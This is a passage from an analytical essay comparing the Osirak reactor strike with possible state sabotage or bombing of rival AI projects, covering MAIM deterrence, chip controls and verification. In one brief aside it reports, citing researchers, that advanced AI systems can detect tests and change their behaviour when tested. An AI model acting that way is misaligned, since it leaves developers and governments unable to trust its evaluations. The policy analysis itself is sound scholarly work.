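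The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a mistake about motives can distort the reading of evidence. American officials assumed that Saddam knew an invasion was coming, and took his failure to cooperate fully with inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons of mass destruction. But there is strong evidence that he did not expect to be invaded, and he may have wanted Iran and his own army to think he had such weapons. The officials thought a ruler with these weapons was far more likely to behave this way than a ruler without them, but for Saddam the two likelihoods were much closer. More reports of the same behavior would therefore have made them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

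### Acting on a small chance of catastrophe

Defenders of preventive strikes argue that a country facing possible annihilation cannot wait for good evidence. After the raid, Begin said that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that there would have been another Holocaust (quoted in Fuhrmann). The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz, in *Israel's Preemptive Attack on Iran* (2025), cites Osirak in arguing that a democracy need not wait until a nuclear threat to its civilians is imminent. He requires that force be the only realistic option and that it not cause unreasonable numbers of civilian casualties.

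There is a sound argument for striking without near-certainty. People insure against unlikely disasters, and a small country that one or two bombs could destroy has no chance to learn from a mistake. Demanding near-certainty would mean accepting a serious risk of destruction to avoid a smaller wrong.

The problem with this reasoning is that it would permit many other attacks. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967 and could have made much the same argument about a hostile neighbor's secret bomb. In 1984 India and Pakistan each considered bombing the other's nuclear sites. Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr plant, a power plant that West German companies were helping to build. If a small probability is enough, almost any enemy reactor or enrichment plant becomes a legitimate target, and each side's fear of being attacked gives the other a further reason to strike first.

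In practice, governments have been more selective than that. Fuhrmann notes that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. A history of war makes hostile intentions more likely, so it is reasonable to consider it. But considering it would not have ruled out an Egyptian strike on Dimona or an Indian strike on Kahuta.

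The strike condition also shows where the argument from catastrophe needs more support. A very large *V* makes the other drawbacks of striking almost irrelevant, but it magnifies the harm of provoking a bomb as much as the benefit of preventing one. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a program exists, and that a strike would cut the chance of a bomb by 30 percentage points if it does. The strike then lowers the overall chance of a bomb only if it would add less than about 1.6 percentage points to that chance when there is no program. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a provoked program would take years, leaving time to stop it by other means. That would justify giving less weight to *t*, but a government acting on a 5 percent suspicion would have to discount *t* almost entirely to justify a strike.

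## Judging the intentions of a rival AI project

Some writers on artificial intelligence make an argument much like Begin's. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A country that built superintelligence well before its rivals might be able to dominate them permanently. A government that feared this might consider attacking a rival's project, and would have to judge from outside what the rival was building and why.

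### Who expects attacks on AI projects

The best-known version comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a government holds back because it expects its AI project to fail, not because it fears for its cities. Its rivals could choose from increasingly severe measures:

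1. Spy on the project.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider or hacker tamper with an AI system during training.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Bomb the data centers.
5. Threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks, and they think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also treats their argument as a forecast of what states will do. But it is more than a forecast, because they want governments to develop the means of sabotage so that the threat is believable.

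In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar standoff, which they call Threat of Sabotage, as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI work. They think such a standoff would slow AI development without much cooperation, but would carry a high risk of war. It could be stable only if each country could detect and stop a dangerous project within the rival's breakout time, which is how long the rival would need to secretly advance past the permitted level.

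In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes urged the US government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, emphasized the possibility of attacks on Chinese data centers. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The Chinese news site Guancha reported the proposal under a headline calling it utterly reckless (观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026)). Guancha objected that Stokes was using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

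Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, warned in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that talk of bombing data centers was spreading from military journals and Silicon Valley to capitals around the world. He called it irresponsible.

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites a report that this was perhaps the first time a state had deliberately targeted commercial data centers to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence capabilities. The attack shows that data centers are vulnerable, but Iran was already at war, so it is weak evidence that a government would bomb one in peacetime to stop AGI.

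### The data center and the reactor

Like Osirak, a large data center is expensive, hard to hide, and usable for both civilian and military purposes. But making plutonium quickly at Osirak would have required visible changes, including uranium around the core and extra cooling. A data center may look much the same from outside whether it is running an existing system for customers or training a dangerous new one.

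A mistaken strike on a commercial data center would also harm civilians more than a mistaken strike on Osirak. The reactor would have served a small group of Iraqi scientists, whereas commercial data centers support banks and hospitals, and Dawn reports that damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. A large data center is also weaker evidence of intent than Iraq's reactor was, because almost any rich country would build one.

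Hendrycks and colleagues want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Separating them might work for finished products, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose system that can do both kinds of work.

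### The chip supplier and the fuel supplier

France could limit what Iraq did with Osirak by controlling its fuel. The countries that supply advanced AI chips have some of the same power, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to uranium. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American controls on chip exports to China are really about advanced AI. It says training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and experts think the number could reach millions by 2030.

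A chip supplier has less control over a customer than France had over Iraq. Osirak would have used up several loads of fuel a year, so France could have stopped the reactor within months by withholding deliveries. Chips keep working for years, so a supplier that cuts off a customer can slow the growth of the customer's computing power but cannot shut down its existing data centers.

There is also no agreed figure for how many chips or how much computing makes an AI system dangerous, whereas the IAEA's yardsticks for HEU and plutonium came from the physics of a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no clear finish line. Any limit set today would go out of date as engineers learned to get the same capability from less computing.

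In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments counting chips and data centers could miss advances in algorithms, system design and the efficient use of data, which may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials in two American administrations said they were surprised.

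He also describes a possible false alarm in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Iraq's stock of yellowcake raised a similar question about intentions, but it was better evidence of a hidden plan because a large stock of chips has many ordinary uses.

Missing a real danger might be just as easy. Barnett and Scher point out that a rival could probably detect a new system's main training run if the run needed a huge number of chips. But if a little further training could make an existing system dangerous, there might be no warning. They add that once AI systems can do AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited computing power. Engineers could calculate Osirak's maximum plutonium output from its power and supply of neutrons, but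 nobody can yet calculate how capable an AI system could become with a given number of chips.

David Abecassis concluded in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the proposed limits on AI development were unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilizing measures could make the impulse to attack less dangerous. They may be right about what governments would want to do, but a frightened government with poor information is also more likely to attack a harmless project. Arnold describes how this fear could escalate, with each side considering an attack because it expects the other to attack first.

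### What leaders say

American leaders have been open about wanting to win the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States start a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. These statements are much better documented than the *al-Thawra* quotation Begin used, but they don't show what American officials would do with a lead.

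China has said less about AGI than the United States has. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Stokes writes that AGI does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. An analyst in Beijing could therefore find more public evidence of a race in the United States than an American analyst could find in China. But China's relative silence is only mildly reassuring, because Saddam seems to have talked about the bomb less once he had a secret program.

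It is also unclear whose statements count. Saddam controlled Iraq's nuclear effort, whereas private companies are building the most advanced American AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that foreign governments may overestimate how closely these companies work with the state. They cite research on reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. A foreign analyst could therefore mistake a chief executive's boast to investors for national policy.

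### Inspecting AI systems

Patell and Guest say that a rival could feel safe only if the AI systems it knows about lack either the ability or the inclination to help threaten its survival, and if there are no dangerous systems it does not know about.

IAEA inspectors in Iraq failed to solve the second problem during the 1980s. Patell and Guest think that ruling out hidden AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments start recording the location of every AI chip now, and agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines.

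The first has no close nuclear equivalent. An inspector could measure the enrichment of a fuel element and return later to check that the element was still there. A developer can train an AI system to refuse certain requests, but users often get around such training, and it can be removed cheaply by anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A system might therefore pass an inspection and then be changed, much as Osirak's operators might have added uranium between visits.

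Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI systems to inspect the code and activity inside a data center and report only whether the operator was following the rules, without revealing trade secrets. Arnold objects that such tools do not yet exist and might not be ready in time. Until they are, governments would depend heavily on spying, which a rival could easily mistake for an attempt to steal its technology.

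Barnett and Scher also point out that an AI project's security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and, if necessary, sabotage it. A government is unlikely to leave a valuable project so exposed for long, and a credible threat of attack would be a strong reason to hide it. Iraq hid its nuclear work after the 1981 raid. If countries did the same with AI, sabotage would reduce the visibility that the standoff depends on.

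### How the leading country might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint for the United States if rivals fear it is about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States would make a believable commitment not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. This is difficult because a loss that seems large today might be trivial to a country made vastly more powerful by AI. A government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because power changes those already there.

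They examine four kinds of costly signal, drawn from the study of international relations.

| Signal | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Breaking a promise would be costly | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country might not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | The country pays now, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilizing troops | An aggressive government would also pay to avoid an early attack |
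| Installment costs | The country pays later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | A government planning aggression would accept these costs too |
| Reducible costs | The country pays now and recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow | The sum might have to be enormous |

The examples of sunk and installment costs come from studies of how countries show they are willing to fight. Patell and Guest use them to explain why such costs would do little to demonstrate restraint. An aggressive country would readily accept these costs because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding attack until its advantage is complete. For the same reason, Iraq's clean inspection record in 1981 was limited evidence of peaceful intent, since a government planning to misuse Osirak later would also have kept its fuel in order until the reactor was running.

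A stronger commitment would make aggression impossible instead of just discouraging it. For example, the United States could build AI systems that always refused to help undermine another country's sovereignty. But developers do not know how to guarantee such behavior, and rivals could not easily verify it. Ordinary scientific discoveries made with AI might also lead to new weapons, even if the AI systems refused to help attack anyone.

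Patell and Guest are more hopeful about combining several imperfect measures, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. If so, making them somewhat less afraid might be enough. Begin's government might have been hard to reassure this way, since it already believed Iraq wanted to destroy Israel.

### How hard AI progress is to measure

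Experts disagree about how close AGI is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists. In 1980, Israeli forecasts of when Iraq would have a bomb also varied widely, but everyone agreed on what would count as a bomb.

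Tests of existing AI systems do not settle what a rival project intends. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. The most advanced systems can frequently detect tests and sometimes change their behavior in response. Even a developer's own test results may therefore mislead it, and a foreign government would usually know less than the developer.

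The use of AI in AI research is especially hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They think this is arguably an early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI helps build a better one, though they acknowledge that others doubt such an explosion will happen. A worried rival could see the agents as the start of an explosion and conclude that the chance to intervene may be closing, or see them as merely useful software tools and conclude that there is time to wait for better evidence.

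China's aims are no easier to judge. In the CNAS report, Stokes compared four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concluded that the best description might be a messy mixture of all four. He also warned that AGI might arrive gradually and in a way outsiders couldn't observe. In that case, a government that waited for a clear sign before acting might never get one.

### Rivals with nuclear weapons

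Unlike Iraq when Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that cyberattacks or strikes could eliminate a rival's program. Copies of an AI model's weights could survive an attack, as Iraq's highly enriched uranium did, and they are much easier to move than uranium.

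However, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a preventive war. They think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so the two sides could estimate each other's strength differently, which would add to the danger. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and researchers at the RAND Corporation near the low end.

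A government that attacked a rival's AI program would risk nuclear retaliation, a far greater danger than any Israel faced in 1981. It would also gain less, because a dispersed AI program is hard to destroy. The case for attacking is therefore much weaker than it was at Osirak, even for a government as suspicious of its rival as Israel was of Iraq. These risks and limits do less to discourage secret sabotage, which a government might hope to deny.

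According to CNAS, the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A government could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious project before acting on its fears, though it would still need a way to check the answer. The talks would also have to continue through changes of leadership, unlike the American exchanges with Begin about Osirak.
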